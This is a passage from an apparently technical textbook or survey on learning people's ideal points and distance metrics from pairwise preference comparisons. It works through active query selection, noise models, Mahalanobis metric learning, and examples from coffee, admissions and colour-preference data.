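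Tversky's 1977 paper contains a similar result that doesn't involve taste. He asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent said Sweden, 15 per cent Poland and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent said Sweden, 26 per cent Norway and 60 per cent Hungary. If each person had a fixed ordering, nobody who would choose Sweden from the first set would choose Hungary from the second, so Hungary's share could rise to at most 36 + 15 = 51 per cent. Different people answered the two versions, so chance might explain the remaining nine points, but Tversky found similar shifts with other sets of countries. He suggested that the countries on offer affect which features people use to group them. On this account, people group Austria with Sweden when Poland is present, because Poland and Hungary were both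 communist, and group Austria with Hungary when Norway is present, because Norway and Sweden are both Nordic.

Other effects of adding an option are easier to reconcile with ideal points. If half of a group prefers coffee with one teaspoon of sugar and half prefers three, a new cup with slightly more than three should take most of its drinkers from the three-teaspoon cup. A model with one set of scores for the whole group doesn't predict this. For example, if all three cups have the same score, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options gives each a third of the choices. *An Ideal-Point Probabilistic Choice Model for Heterogeneous Preferences* accounts for such substitution by estimating how ideal points are distributed across the group. But fixed ideal points cannot explain the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes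 more people choose the better one. If each person's ordering of the options is fixed, adding an option can't increase the number of people who choose an existing one.

Choices that depend on the set of options are not necessarily hard to learn. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a person who always chooses the option in a fixed position along a line, such as the middle cup of any three ranked by sweetness, and so has no ideal amount of sugar. The learner starts with three cups, removes the one the person chooses, adds a new cup and asks again, until no new cups are left. The two that remain are the least and the most sweet, which the person would never choose from any set of three.

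The learner then includes one of these two cups in every question. If it is the least sweet, the person's choice shows which of the other two is less sweet, so each question works as a pairwise comparison. An ordinary sorting method can then order the remaining n − 2 cups with a number of questions roughly proportional to n log n. The learner doesn't find out which end of the line is the sweet one, but can still predict every choice. The method assumes the person applies the same rule without error.

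A pairwise comparison has no third option, which removes the most obvious source of these effects. But developers don't always collect comparisons one pair at a time. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank four to nine answers together, then split each ranking into pairs. The other answers may have influenced how people ranked any given pair. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so this data can't show whether a person's separate comparisons would have been transitive.

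Pukdee and colleagues prove that when comparison data do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training fits the scores so that the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal and every predicted probability is one half. If they compare A and B ten times as often as each other pair, the fitted model gives A a 76 per cent chance of beating B, A a 64 per cent chance of beating C, and C a 64 per cent chance of beating B. The last two predictions reverse the raters' preferences. An ideal-point model with a logistic link cannot do better, because it is a Bradley–Terry model with restricted scores.

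The paper proves results about such data but does not measure how often human raters produce cycles. A developer could measure this by asking the same person to compare all three pairs among three answers to one prompt, then repeating the questions on another day. A dataset in which each rater compares only one pair of answers per prompt, and only once, cannot be used for this.

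## Finding one person's ideal point by asking comparisons

If someone judges options by their distance from a fixed ideal, a researcher who knows where the options lie can choose questions that find that ideal quickly. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 options, but the answers to a few of them can determine the rest. Suppose the embedding (the options' positions) is known, distance is Euclidean and, to begin with, the person never makes a mistake.

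### Binary search on a line

When the items lie on a line, the researcher can list the midpoints of all pairs in order, ask about the pair in the middle, discard the half of the list that the answer settles, and repeat.

Suppose options A, B, C and D are at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and a person's ideal is 2.5. The midpoint of B and C is 2, and the person prefers C, so the ideal is above 2. The midpoint of B and D is 4, and they prefer B, so it is below 4. The midpoint of A and D is 3.5, and they prefer A, so it is below 3.5. Everyone with an ideal between 2 and 3.5 has the ordering CBAD, so the researcher can infer the person's preferences for the other three pairs without asking.

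With 100 options, the midpoints divide the line into 4,951 cells, and 13 questions are enough to find the person's cell because 13 answers can distinguish up to 2¹³ = 8,192 cells. If the researcher knew nothing about the options' positions, any of the 100! orderings would be possible, and no sorting method could guarantee the right one with fewer than 525 questions.

The same counting gives a minimum number of questions for any number of dimensions. Since each question has two possible answers, q questions can distinguish at most 2^q orderings. The number of orderings that the geometry allows grows like n^(2d), so Jamieson and Nowak conclude that a researcher needs at least about 2d·log₂ n questions. For 100 options in the plane there are 12,092,026 possible orderings, so the exact minimum is 24. The formula gives 27 because it leaves out terms that do not grow with n.

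### Asking only what earlier answers leave open

In two or more dimensions the bisecting hyperplanes cross each other, so there is no ordered list to cut in half. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the options in random order and start with the first.
2. Take the next option and go through its comparisons with the options already ranked.
3. Ask the person about a comparison only if their earlier answers leave it open. Otherwise, infer the answer.
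4. Once the new option has its place in the ranking, return to step 2.

The earlier answers confine the ideal point to a region bounded by hyperplanes. If a comparison's hyperplane cuts through that region, its answer is still uncertain. Linear programming can check this by looking for one point in the region nearer to the new option and another nearer to the old one. If only one of these points exists, the answer is already certain.

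The table applies the algorithm to the person at 2.5, with the options in the random order C, A, D, B.

| Pair | Midpoint | Ideal point so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.5 | anywhere | ask: C |
| D and C | 5 | above 1.5 | ask: C |
| D and A | 3.5 | 1.5 to 5 | ask: A |
| B and C | 2 | 1.5 to 3.5 | ask: C |
| B and A | 0.5 | 2 to 3.5 | infer B |
| B and D | 4 | 2 to 3.5 | infer B |

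The algorithm needs four questions here, one more than binary search. It can infer that the person prefers B to A only because it uses the options' positions. The person's preferences for C over A, A over D and C over B don't by themselves determine whether the person prefers B to A.

Jamieson and Nowak also save computing time by using binary search to place each new option in the existing ranking. This requires checking about n·log₂ n comparisons instead of all n(n−1)/2.

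### The average and the worst case

Most comparisons are settled because the region soon becomes small. When the researcher has ranked 50 options in the plane, their bisectors form 731,326 cells. The bisector between a 51st option and one of the 50 passes through only 1,226 of these cells. If the person is equally likely to be in any cell, the chance that this comparison is open is about 1 in 600. On average, only 0.08 of the 50 comparisons with the new option are open.

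For k ranked options in d dimensions, there are roughly k^(2d)/(2^d d!) cells, and a new hyperplane passes through roughly k^(2d−2)/(2^(d−1) (d−1)!) of them. That is a fraction of about 2d/k², so the k new comparisons lead to about 2d/k questions on average. Adding this up over all the options gives a total proportional to d·log n. Jamieson and Nowak derive this average for the case where all possible orderings are equally likely. If no ordering is more than c times as likely as it would be in that case, the average is at most c times as large.

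Their derivation assumes that if all orderings of the n options are equally likely, so are the orderings of the options ranked so far. This is only roughly true. When options A, B, C and D are at 0, 1, 3 and 7, four of the seven possible orderings rank A, B and C in the order CBA, and the other three rank them ABC, BAC and BCA. The argument is therefore better as an explanation of the growth rate than as an exact bound.

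Simulations support the growth rate. Jamieson and Nowak placed 100 options and an ideal point at random in a cube, in 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dimensions, and repeated each case 25 times. The number of questions never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum. In ten dimensions that minimum is about 100, so the algorithm needed at most about 200 of the 4,950 possible comparisons. The advantage shrinks as dimensions are added. With 99 or more dimensions, every ordering is possible, so the minimum is again 525.

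Some people may still have to answer many more questions than average, because the researcher must ask one question for every side of a person's cell to be certain of the ordering. Crossing a side swaps two adjacent options in the ordering and changes nothing else, so if the researcher never asks about those two, both orderings fit all the answers.

An ordering has n − 1 pairs of neighbours, so a cell has at most n − 1 sides. With 100 options in the plane, the average is just under four, but Jamieson and Nowak show that a cell can have all 99 if the options lie along a parabola. With four options at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), for example, a person has the ordering ABCD when

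u₁ + u₂ < 1, u₁ + 3u₂ < 9 and u₁ + 5u₂ < 35.

People at (2, 0), (−14, 8) and (−64, 20) each violate exactly one of these conditions, and their orderings are BACD, ACBD and ABDC. Any choice of questions must therefore include all three neighbouring pairs. This problem cannot arise on a line, because a cell there has at most two ends.

### Voting when people repeat their mistakes

One wrong answer can make the estimate badly wrong, because it puts the ideal point on the wrong side of a hyperplane and the algorithm then infers other answers from that error. Repeating each question whose answer can't be inferred, and taking the majority answer, removes only the errors that vary between repetitions.

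To handle errors that persist, Jamieson and Nowak compare two options, x and y, indirectly through other options. The researcher picks a third option z and asks the person to compare it with both. If they prefer x to z and z to y, that counts as a vote for x. If they prefer y to z and z to x, that counts as a vote for y. Any other pair of answers counts for neither.

Suppose the person really prefers x to y, and each answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If z is between x and y in the person's ordering, it produces a vote for x with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a vote for y with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If z is not between them, it produces a vote only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, and the probability is 0.16 for a vote for x and 0.16 for a vote for y. These votes add noise but favour neither x nor y.

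The researcher doesn't know which options are between x and y, but can list every option whose comparison with x or with y is not yet settled. This list includes every option in between, because if an option z were in between and its comparisons with x and y were both settled, the comparison of x with y would be settled too. Jamieson and Nowak argue that at least a third of the list should be in between. If exactly a third is, 15 go-betweens would give 4.8 votes for x and 1.8 for y on average, and would require 30 questions.

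When x and y are close together in the ordering, the list may be too short for a vote. The algorithm then skips the new option, so it may rank only some of the options. In theory, with high probability, it ranks at least n/(2V + 1) of them correctly, where V is the number of go-betweens. This guarantee is weak because, with 100 options, it would cover only four of them at V = 15, and the formula for the probability gives a positive number only when V is at least 33, even for a person who never errs.

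Jamieson and Nowak nevertheless tried the method with V = 15 on human judgements of how similar 100 sonar sounds were. They first used the judgements to embed the sounds in two or three dimensions. Then they made each sound in turn the ideal point and ranked the others by their similarity to it. The table compares the human judgements with two orderings, one from distances in the embedding and the other from the voting algorithm.

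| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs requested | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| Pairs wrongly ordered by the embedding | 23% | 21% |
| Pairs wrongly ordered by the algorithm | 31% | 29% |

The algorithm adds only eight percentage points to the embedding's own error, which Jamieson and Nowak consider almost as good as one could hope for. But the embedding's error is large. A random ordering would get half the pairs wrong, and distances in the plane remove only a little more than half of that error. Adding a third dimension barely helps. The measured error may also be too low, because the embedding was tested on the same judgements used to build it.

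Without repeated judgements, we cannot tell how much of the 23 per cent is inconsistency and how much is a real failure of the model. The data also provide no direct evidence about preference, because the listeners judged how alike the sounds were.

The savings are smaller than the percentages suggest. The algorithm requested about 700 comparisons in two dimensions and 900 in three, while an ordinary sort of 99 sounds needs only a little over 500 if every answer is right. The algorithm uses the extra comparisons to guard against wrong answers, which an ordinary sort doesn't do.

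### What random questions reveal

Many datasets contain comparisons that were not chosen to be informative. Jamieson and Nowak prove that such data are a poor way to find someone's exact ordering. The questions must include the pair that defines each side of the person's cell, and a cell in d dimensions has at least d sides. If the questions are drawn at random from all the pairs, the chance of including d particular pairs is roughly the share of pairs asked, raised to the power d. For 100 options in the plane, the researcher would need to ask at least 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs for an even chance of knowing the ordering.

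Random questions are much better at finding the approximate position of the ideal point. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) proves that if the point is within a distance R of the origin, a number of random comparisons proportional to d·R/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, locates it to within ε. Doubling the number of questions therefore roughly halves the error.

The two results are compatible because a researcher can know almost all of an ordering without being certain of the whole. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 of the 4,950 midpoints on a line, chosen at random. The chance that they include both ends of the person's cell is about 1 in 2,500. But the nearest midpoint asked about on each side of the person is, on average, only about 50 places away along the line. The answers therefore leave about 97 comparisons open and determine the other 98 per cent.

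Jamieson and Nowak have a related result for a researcher who correctly ranks k options chosen at random, then picks any possible ordering of all n options that agrees with that ranking. The expected share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most proportional to d/k². Ranking k options by asking about every pair takes about k²/2 questions, so here too the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of questions.

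Massimino and Davenport also prove that no fixed set of questions can do much better. Any m hyperplanes divide the space into a limited number of cells, and if too few of them cover the ball of radius R, at least one must be wide. To guarantee an error below ε for everyone in the ball, a researcher who chooses all the questions in advance needs at least about 0.74·d·R/ε questions. In ten dimensions, locating everyone to within R/10 takes at least 74 questions, and locating them to within R/100 takes at least 736.

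The spread of the options also matters. If they are all close to the origin, their bisectors pass close to it too, so the answers reveal the ideal point's direction but not its distance from the origin. If the options are too spread out, many bisectors miss the ball, and everyone gives the same answer to those comparisons. According to the theory, each coordinate should be drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2R²/d. In 1,000 simulated trials in the plane, with 50 comparisons each, the error was lowest near that value.

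Finding the ideal point takes more questions when answers can be wrong. If every answer is correct, each one confines the ideal point to one side of a hyperplane, and the nearest of m random hyperplanes is typically at a distance from the point proportional to 1/m. If answers can be wrong, the researcher has to average over many of them, and the guaranteed error falls only as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many questions. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) describes the same two rates in a different problem, estimating a probability distribution with the help of quality labels or preferences.

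Massimino and Davenport's guarantee holds even if an adversary reverses whichever answers do the most harm. However, the constants in the proof are so loose that the guarantee is informative only if fewer than about 1 answer in 475 is wrong. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons in five dimensions, they reversed the answers whose hyperplanes were furthest from the ideal point, and the error began to grow rapidly only when more than about 17 per cent of the answers were wrong.

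A researcher who can adapt the questions to earlier answers needs far fewer of them to reach high accuracy. Massimino and Davenport propose working in stages. After each stage, the researcher draws new options around the current estimate, with half the previous spread, so each stage halves the error. Improving the accuracy tenfold then takes three or four more stages instead of ten times as many questions. The proof assumes error-free answers. In simulations with few questions in total, using more stages made the results worse, because the first stages estimated the ideal point wrongly and later stages drew options around that wrong estimate.

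The method also requires the researcher to be able to create new options at almost any point in the space. This is realistic for drinks, whose ingredients can be varied freely, but not for a catalogue of films. For a fixed collection, Massimino and Davenport use the existing options closest to the points they would have chosen.

### Choosing questions by expected information

Neither of these methods accounts for possible errors when choosing the next question. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) do so with a Bayesian approach in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*. They start with a probability distribution over all possible ideal points and update it after every answer, modelling the probability of each answer as a logistic function of the difference between squared distances. An answer makes the points it contradicts less likely but does not rule them out. Their estimate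 is the mean of the distribution.

The researcher then looks for the question with the largest expected information gain. This is the current uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty about it that would remain if the ideal point were known. The table shows three questions for a case with two equally likely ideal points. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit.

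| Probability of choosing x from the first ideal point | From the second | Uncertainty now | If the ideal point were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A question can therefore have an even chance of either answer and still be uninformative. A person choosing between two identical coffees is equally likely to pick either, but the choice reveals nothing about their preferences. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommend questions for which the model is uncertain but the person can give a clear answer.

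Calculating the gain for every pair is slow, so Canal and colleagues propose two approximations. Let s be the standard deviation of the current distribution along the line joining x and y, and let κ measure how reliably people answer this question. The first rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

2κ‖x − y‖s − λ|p − ½|,

where p is the predicted probability of choosing x and λ sets the balance between the two terms. It favours pairs that differ in a direction where the ideal point is still uncertain, and penalises those with a predictable answer. They call the rule "equiprobable, max-variance", or EPMV.

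The other rule, "mean-cut, max-variance" (MCMV), replaces |p − ½| with the distance from the current estimate to the bisecting hyperplane. A hyperplane through the estimate does not always split the probability equally, but when the uncertainty is large, each answer has a probability of at least about 0.37. MCMV is faster because calculating p for each pair requires going through a large sample of possible ideal points, while calculating the distance requires only their mean. With 1,000 sampled points, 10,000 pairs and four dimensions, EPMV takes on the order of 40 million steps per question and MCMV takes fewer than 200,000.

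To test these rules, Canal and colleagues embedded 10,000 foods in four dimensions, using 958,479 human judgements of which foods were more alike. They simulated people with random ideal points and asked each 80 questions, with 50 trials per method. Both rules were about as accurate as maximising information gain directly. All three methods located the ideal point more accurately than random questions, Massimino and Davenport's stages, or a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm that repeated each question and took the majority answer. They also better predicted how the simulated people would rank 15 random foods.

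Random questions with Bayesian estimation also beat both older methods of choosing questions. So in this test, allowing for errors when interpreting the answers mattered more than the older methods' careful choice of questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jamieson and Nowak, whose algorithm produces an ordering and had to be extended to estimate a point.

The simulated people also followed the ideal-point model exactly. When Canal and colleagues generated errors from a normal distribution but still assumed a logistic link, every method became less accurate and the order of the methods stayed the same. This is a mild departure from the model, and they did not test larger ones, such as an ideal that changes or a person who has two favourites.

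The answer to even a perfect question provides at most one bit, and halving the error in all d coordinates requires d bits. Canal and colleagues prove a corresponding lower bound on the typical error of any method, and this bound halves only once every d questions.

### Creating the options to compare

With a constant κ, the EPMV formula favours options that are far apart, because in the squared-distance model people choose most consistently between very different options. But Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people find it hard to compare options that have too little in common, as well as options that are nearly identical.

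Their model assumes that people's errors in judging a squared distance grow in proportion to that squared distance. If a and b are the squared distances of x and y from the ideal point, the probability of choosing x is

h((b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²))),

where h is the link function and a larger σ means less reliable answers. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so people are less consistent when choosing between two options far from their ideal.

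Suppose that a researcher's best estimate of someone's ideal coffee temperature is 60 °C and the true ideal is 62 °C. With a logistic link and σ = 0.5, the model gives these probabilities for three pairs centred on the estimate:

| Temperatures | Probability of choosing the warmer cup |
|---|---|
| 59.8 and 60.2 °C | 0.63 |
| 58 and 62 °C | 0.88 |
| 40 and 80 °C | 0.63 |

All three questions test whether the ideal is above 60 °C, but the person's answer is most reliable for the middle pair. The cups in the first pair are too similar to tell apart well, and those in the last pair are both far from what the person wants.

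Nadagouda and colleagues use this model to calculate the best pair directly instead of searching through existing pairs. Their method, Info-Synth, puts the midpoint of the two options at the current estimate, so that both answers are equally likely, and separates the options along the direction in which the ideal point is most uncertain. A one-dimensional search then finds the best distance between them, starting from the overall uncertainty. As the estimate improves, the options move closer together. The derivation treats the current uncertainty as a normal distribution and optimises the two parts of the information gain separately, so the resulting pair is only approximately the best.

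If the researcher cannot create new options, replacing each calculated point with its nearest existing option may make the comparison less informative, because the new pair can have a different midpoint and direction. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore judge pairs as a whole. In few dimensions, they estimate how much less information each existing pair would give than the calculated pair. In many dimensions, they first use a score that takes less computation. It penalises a pair if its midpoint is far from the estimated ideal point, or if its direction or separation differs from that of the calculated pair. They then compute the exact information gain only for the most promising pairs.

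In simulations with 100 questions, Info-Synth located ideal points in four dimensions more accurately than randomly created pairs did. It did about as well as an earlier method for creating options when answers had almost no error (σ = 0.001) and clearly better than that method when σ was 0.1, but the earlier method was designed for a different model of errors, and there were only five trials. In ten dimensions with a fixed set of 100 options, choosing whole pairs matched an exhaustive search in less time, while a method based on each point's nearest neighbours stopped improving.

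Another test used Info-Synth to tune three settings of a simulated robot so that it followed a path smoothly. By changing the settings, the researchers could create any pair of movements to compare. Info-Synth produced the smallest tracking errors, but the preferences came from a program that measured those errors, not from a person.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested their method on real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. An arbitrary point in an embedding has no text attached, so they chose questions from comparisons that people had already made. They reduced each summary's embedding to 128 dimensions and estimated a separate ideal point for each of three people, who had made 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons. Their shortcut predicted choices about as accurately as an exhaustive search and selected each question much faster.

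This is evidence that the shortcut saves computing time, but the test did not compare the ideal-point model with other models of the same people. It also involved far more questions than most users would answer. In 128 dimensions, the lower bound that Canal and colleagues proved halves only once every 128 questions, however well a researcher chooses them. Ten answers can therefore reveal only a little about a person's ideal point, unless other people's answers have already narrowed down where it could be.

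## Learning the distance together with the ideal points

The methods for choosing questions assume that the researcher knows how to measure distance. But someone has to decide how much a teaspoon of sugar counts relative to a splash of milk, and in the first coffee example, changing the units reversed the prediction. Embeddings from AI models have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, warn that Euclidean distance in such an embedding may not capture how people see the relations between items. For instance, an embedding might separate chatbot answers mainly by topic, while users comparing two answers to the same question care about tone. One remedy is to learn the distance from the same comparisons used to estimate the ideal points.

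### Weighting and combining features

A Mahalanobis distance is defined by a matrix M, a square table of numbers with a row and a column for each feature. The squared distance between x and y is

‖x − y‖²_M = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y).

If there are two features, and the options differ by s on the first and k on the second, this is

M₁₁s² + 2M₁₂sk + M₂₂k².

M₁₁ and M₂₂ are the weights of the two features, and M₁₂ determines how they interact. If both weights are 1 and M₁₂ is 0, the distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. M must be symmetric and positive definite, which means the formula gives a positive number for any two different points.

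The earlier formula for coffee, s² + k² + sk, has M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = ½. Here s is the number of teaspoons of sugar above the ideal and k is the excess milk in units of 10 millilitres. A cup with one unit too much of both has a squared distance of 3. A cup with one unit too much sugar and one unit too little milk has a squared distance of 1, because for this person the two errors partly offset each other.

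The same formula can be written as 0.75(s + k)² + 0.25(s − k)², so the total of sugar and milk counts three times as much as the difference between them. Every Mahalanobis distance can likewise be written with separate weights on d combinations of the original features. Stretching the space along those combinations turns the distance into Euclidean distance, so once M is known, the earlier results about cells, orderings and choosing questions apply.

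### A substitution that makes the problem linear

A person compares x and y by the difference between their squared distances from u. Multiplying out gives

‖x − u‖²_M − ‖y − u‖²_M = xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2uᵀM(x − y).

The term that depends only on u cancels, as it did with Euclidean distance. What remains is awkward because M and u are both unknown and the last term multiplies them together. Canal and colleagues treat the product as an unknown in its own right. They define the pseudo-ideal point v = −2Mu, which turns the difference into

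xᵀMx − yᵀMy + v · (x − y).

Each unknown is now multiplied only by known features of the options. After finding M and v, the researcher can recover the ideal point as u = −½M⁻¹v.

On a line, M is a single number m. Suppose a coffee drinker could report differences in squared distance exactly. The cup with one teaspoon of sugar is 5.2 nearer to their ideal than the unsweetened cup, and the cup with three teaspoons is 1.6 further from it than the cup with one. This gives two equations:

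m + v = −5.2 and 8m + 2v = 1.6.

The solution is m = 2 and v = −7.2, so the ideal is 7.2/4 = 1.8 teaspoons.

Real people only say which cup they prefer, so each answer gives an inequality instead of an equation. The inequalities are linear in M and v, so fitting M and v is still a convex optimisation problem. An algorithm therefore cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

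Because M is symmetric, it contains d(d+1)/2 separate numbers, and v contains d more. With ten features, there are 55 + 10 = 65 unknowns for one person, as many as in a general quadratic function. With an embedding of 4,096 dimensions, there are about 8.4 million.

The substitution also makes the model slightly more general, because setting m to 0 leaves an ordinary linear score. An ideal-point model can only approximate such a score, by placing the ideal point far from the items.

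### One person's distance

Xu and Davenport developed the first method for learning both the distance and the ideal point from one person's pairwise comparisons. They eliminate the ideal point u instead of using v. Given M and a set of squared distances, a standard formula gives the best-fitting ideal point. Substituting that formula into the equations leaves a linear condition on M and the distances alone.

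Their algorithm searches for an M and a set of distances that roughly satisfy this condition and agree with the person's answers. It penalises an answer unless the preferred option is nearer by a clear margin. It then calculates u from M using the formula. The researcher can then hold u fixed, estimate M again, and keep alternating between the two.

In simulations with 100 options and two features, the method found ideal points and rankings more accurately than two methods that assumed Euclidean distance. When the true distance was Euclidean, learning M reduced accuracy only slightly. In five dimensions, alternating helped mainly with about 40 to 200 comparisons, where it reduced the error by up to nearly 60 per cent. It helped less with fewer comparisons because the answers contained too little information, and less with more comparisons because the first estimate was already good.

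Error-free answers, however many, determine M only up to scale, because doubling M doubles every squared distance and changes no choice. A fixed link function removes this ambiguity, as it did for the unit of the space. If M gives a feature no weight, the person's ideal value for that feature can't be found either. Someone who doesn't care about the colour of the cup will never reveal an ideal colour, but a researcher doesn't need one to predict their choices. If the weight is small but not zero, the estimated ideal value may be far off, but this also has little effect on predictions.

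### Ideal applicants with less than perfect scores

Xu and Davenport applied their method to applications for a doctoral programme in electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech. They used 33 applicants who had won fellowships, 33 who were admitted without one and 34 who were rejected. They treated every applicant in a higher group as preferred to every applicant in a lower one, which gave 3,333 comparisons. The features were each applicant's grade average, a score for their recommendation letters and three scores from the GRE, a standard test for graduate admissions.

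| Feature | Learned ideal | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 4.06 | 4.0 |
| GRE verbal | 158.08 | 170 |
| GRE quantitative | 162.50 | 170 |
| GRE writing | 4.68 | 6 |
| Recommendation letters | 15.28 | 20.09 |

The learned ideal for grades is just above the maximum, so a higher average is always better when everything else is at its ideal level, as one would expect. The other learned ideals are harder to believe. The ideal score on the quantitative test is 162.5, so with everything else at its ideal level, the model ranks an applicant with 156 above one with a perfect 170, because 156 is one point closer to the ideal.

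Xu and Davenport acknowledge that the best value of every feature should be the maximum. They point out that the school judged applicants on much more than these five features, and that large groups of rejected applicants had higher average GRE scores than some fellowship winners. Suppose the committee wanted research experience, and applicants who had it had slightly lower test scores. In data that record only the scores, the committee would seem to prefer moderate scores. The estimated ideal reflects the scores successful applicants tended to have, which may differ from the scores the committee would prefer if applicants were otherwise identical.

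The shape of the model can also create an ideal point inside the range even when more is always better. Suppose each further point on a scale from 0 to 4 is worth half as much as the one before, so that the five scores are worth 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. The parabola that best fits these values peaks at 3.6. The model still ranks the five scores correctly, because 4 is nearer to 3.6 than 3 is, but on a finer scale it would wrongly rank 3.6 above 4.

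The assumption of a best amount is wrong for exam marks and other attributes of which people want as much as possible. For these attributes, an ideal beyond the maximum means only that predicted preference rises across the range, and its exact position should not be interpreted. An ideal well below the maximum may mean that the model lacks a feature or that its curve has the wrong shape. A researcher can check by asking people to compare pairs that differ only in that attribute, or avoid the problem by giving the attribute a linear score.

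The learned M also needs careful interpretation, because its weights depend on the features' units. Xu and Davenport had expected grades, writing and letters to matter most, and the three largest weights were on a difference between grades and writing, a sum of the two, and letters. But these features also have the shortest scales, and a weight in M applies to a squared unit. One point is a quarter of the scale for grades but a fortieth of the scale for the quantitative test, so if both features had the same influence across their full ranges, the weight on grades would be 100 times as large. The units may therefore account for part of the ordering.

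A second dataset contained 88 applicants whom the school had scored from 1 to 10. With four features and less than a fifth of the possible comparisons, the method identified more than 80 per cent of the top 11 applicants and more than 90 per cent of the top 22. It can therefore recover a committee's ranking reasonably well, although one shouldn't take its ideal applicant literally.

### Sharing one distance among many people

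Few people would answer enough questions to determine 65 unknowns, let alone millions. Canal and colleagues reduce the burden by assuming that everyone uses the same M and differs only in their ideal point. With N people, there are then d(d+1)/2 + Nd unknowns in total, so each person has to answer at least

d + d(d+1)/(2N)

questions on average. The table gives this minimum, rounded up, together with the number of different options that the questions must involve.

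| Dimensions | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 66 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 605 | 151 | 106 | 5,151 |
| 4,096 | 8,394,752 | 843,162 | 88,003 | 12,487 | 8,394,753 |

With one person, the number of pairwise judgements needed grows with d², where d is the number of dimensions. Once there are about d people, the number needed from each grows only in proportion to d, as it does when the distance is already known and only the ideal point has to be found.

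Adding people does not reduce the number of options needed, however. A set of n options gives only n − 1 independent comparisons, because the difference between A and C follows from the differences between A and B and between B and C. Canal and colleagues note that collecting enough options could be difficult in high dimensions. For a shoe seller, for example, finding more customers is easier than finding thousands of new shoes.

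These minimums assume that people report exact differences, and Canal and colleagues construct a set of questions that achieves the minimums. They also prove that, for ordinary answers, which may contain errors, a total number of comparisons proportional to d² + Nd (ignoring logarithmic factors) is enough to predict new answers almost as well as the best model of this kind. If the answers follow a known link function, the estimates of M and the pseudo-ideal points also approach the true values as the number of answers grows.

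If only r combinations of features matter, the number of questions each person has to answer is proportional to r instead of d. The proof requires a number of people proportional to d², though Canal and colleagues believe that a number proportional to d would be enough. In a simulation with ten people and ten features, where only one combination of features mattered, the most accurate method encouraged M and all the pseudo-ideal points to share the same few directions. This makes sense because a pseudo-ideal point, v = −2Mu, has no component in a direction that M ignores.

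### Colours

Canal and colleagues tested the shared distance on data in which 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colours, in both orders. The CIELAB system gives each colour three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. Its designers intended equal distances to look like equal differences in colour, so one might expect Euclidean distance to suit this embedding if it suits any.

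Learning a shared M nevertheless predicted people's choices markedly better than learning only the pseudo-ideal points under Euclidean distance. Two colour differences can therefore look equally large but affect people's preferences unequally.

The researchers also fitted a separate M to each person. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, the shared distance predicted slightly better. With many more, the separate distances predicted better. The shared model has 6 + 48 × 3 = 150 numbers to estimate and the separate models have 48 × 9 = 432, so the separate models should need more data. Their better predictions with more data suggest that people weigh the features of colours differently, and that learning these differences doesn't take long when there are only three features.

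Lightness dominated the learned M. Differences in units don't explain this, because CIELAB was designed to make its units comparable. Canal and colleagues conclude that lightness is the feature most strongly related to people's preferences, and they note that this agrees with what the psychologists who collected the data found. But M measures only how sharply liking falls off on either side of a peak. If someone liked colours more the bluer they were, that preference would appear in v, even if M gave the blue-yellow axis no weight.

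A shared distance can also misrepresent people who are unlike the majority. If most coffee drinkers care mainly about sugar and a few care mainly about milk, the learned M will suit the first group. Canal and colleagues warn that this could do harm in applications such as recommending medical treatments, and they advise developers to check accuracy for the worst-served people as well as on average. They add that the learned distance may reproduce a bias shared by most members of an admissions committee, although inspecting M might help someone notice it.

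### When each person answers too few questions

Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, adding more people cannot make up for asking each person too few questions. If each person answers d or fewer questions and the options are in general position, every possible M is consistent with all the answers, even if infinitely many people report exact differences in squared distance.

The reason is visible with three coffees. A is black and unsweetened, B has one teaspoon of sugar, and C has 10 millilitres of milk and no sugar. Someone reports that B is 3 nearer to their ideal than A, and that C is 1 nearer than A. If A is the origin, the two answers mean that

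M₁₁ + v₁ = −3 and M₂₂ + v₂ = −1.

If both weights are 1 and there is no interaction, the ideal coffee has two teaspoons of sugar and 10 millilitres of milk. If the weight on sugar is 2 instead, an ideal of 1.25 teaspoons and 10 millilitres gives the same answers. Whatever M is, some v₁ and v₂ satisfy both equations. A second person adds two more equations but also two more unknowns.

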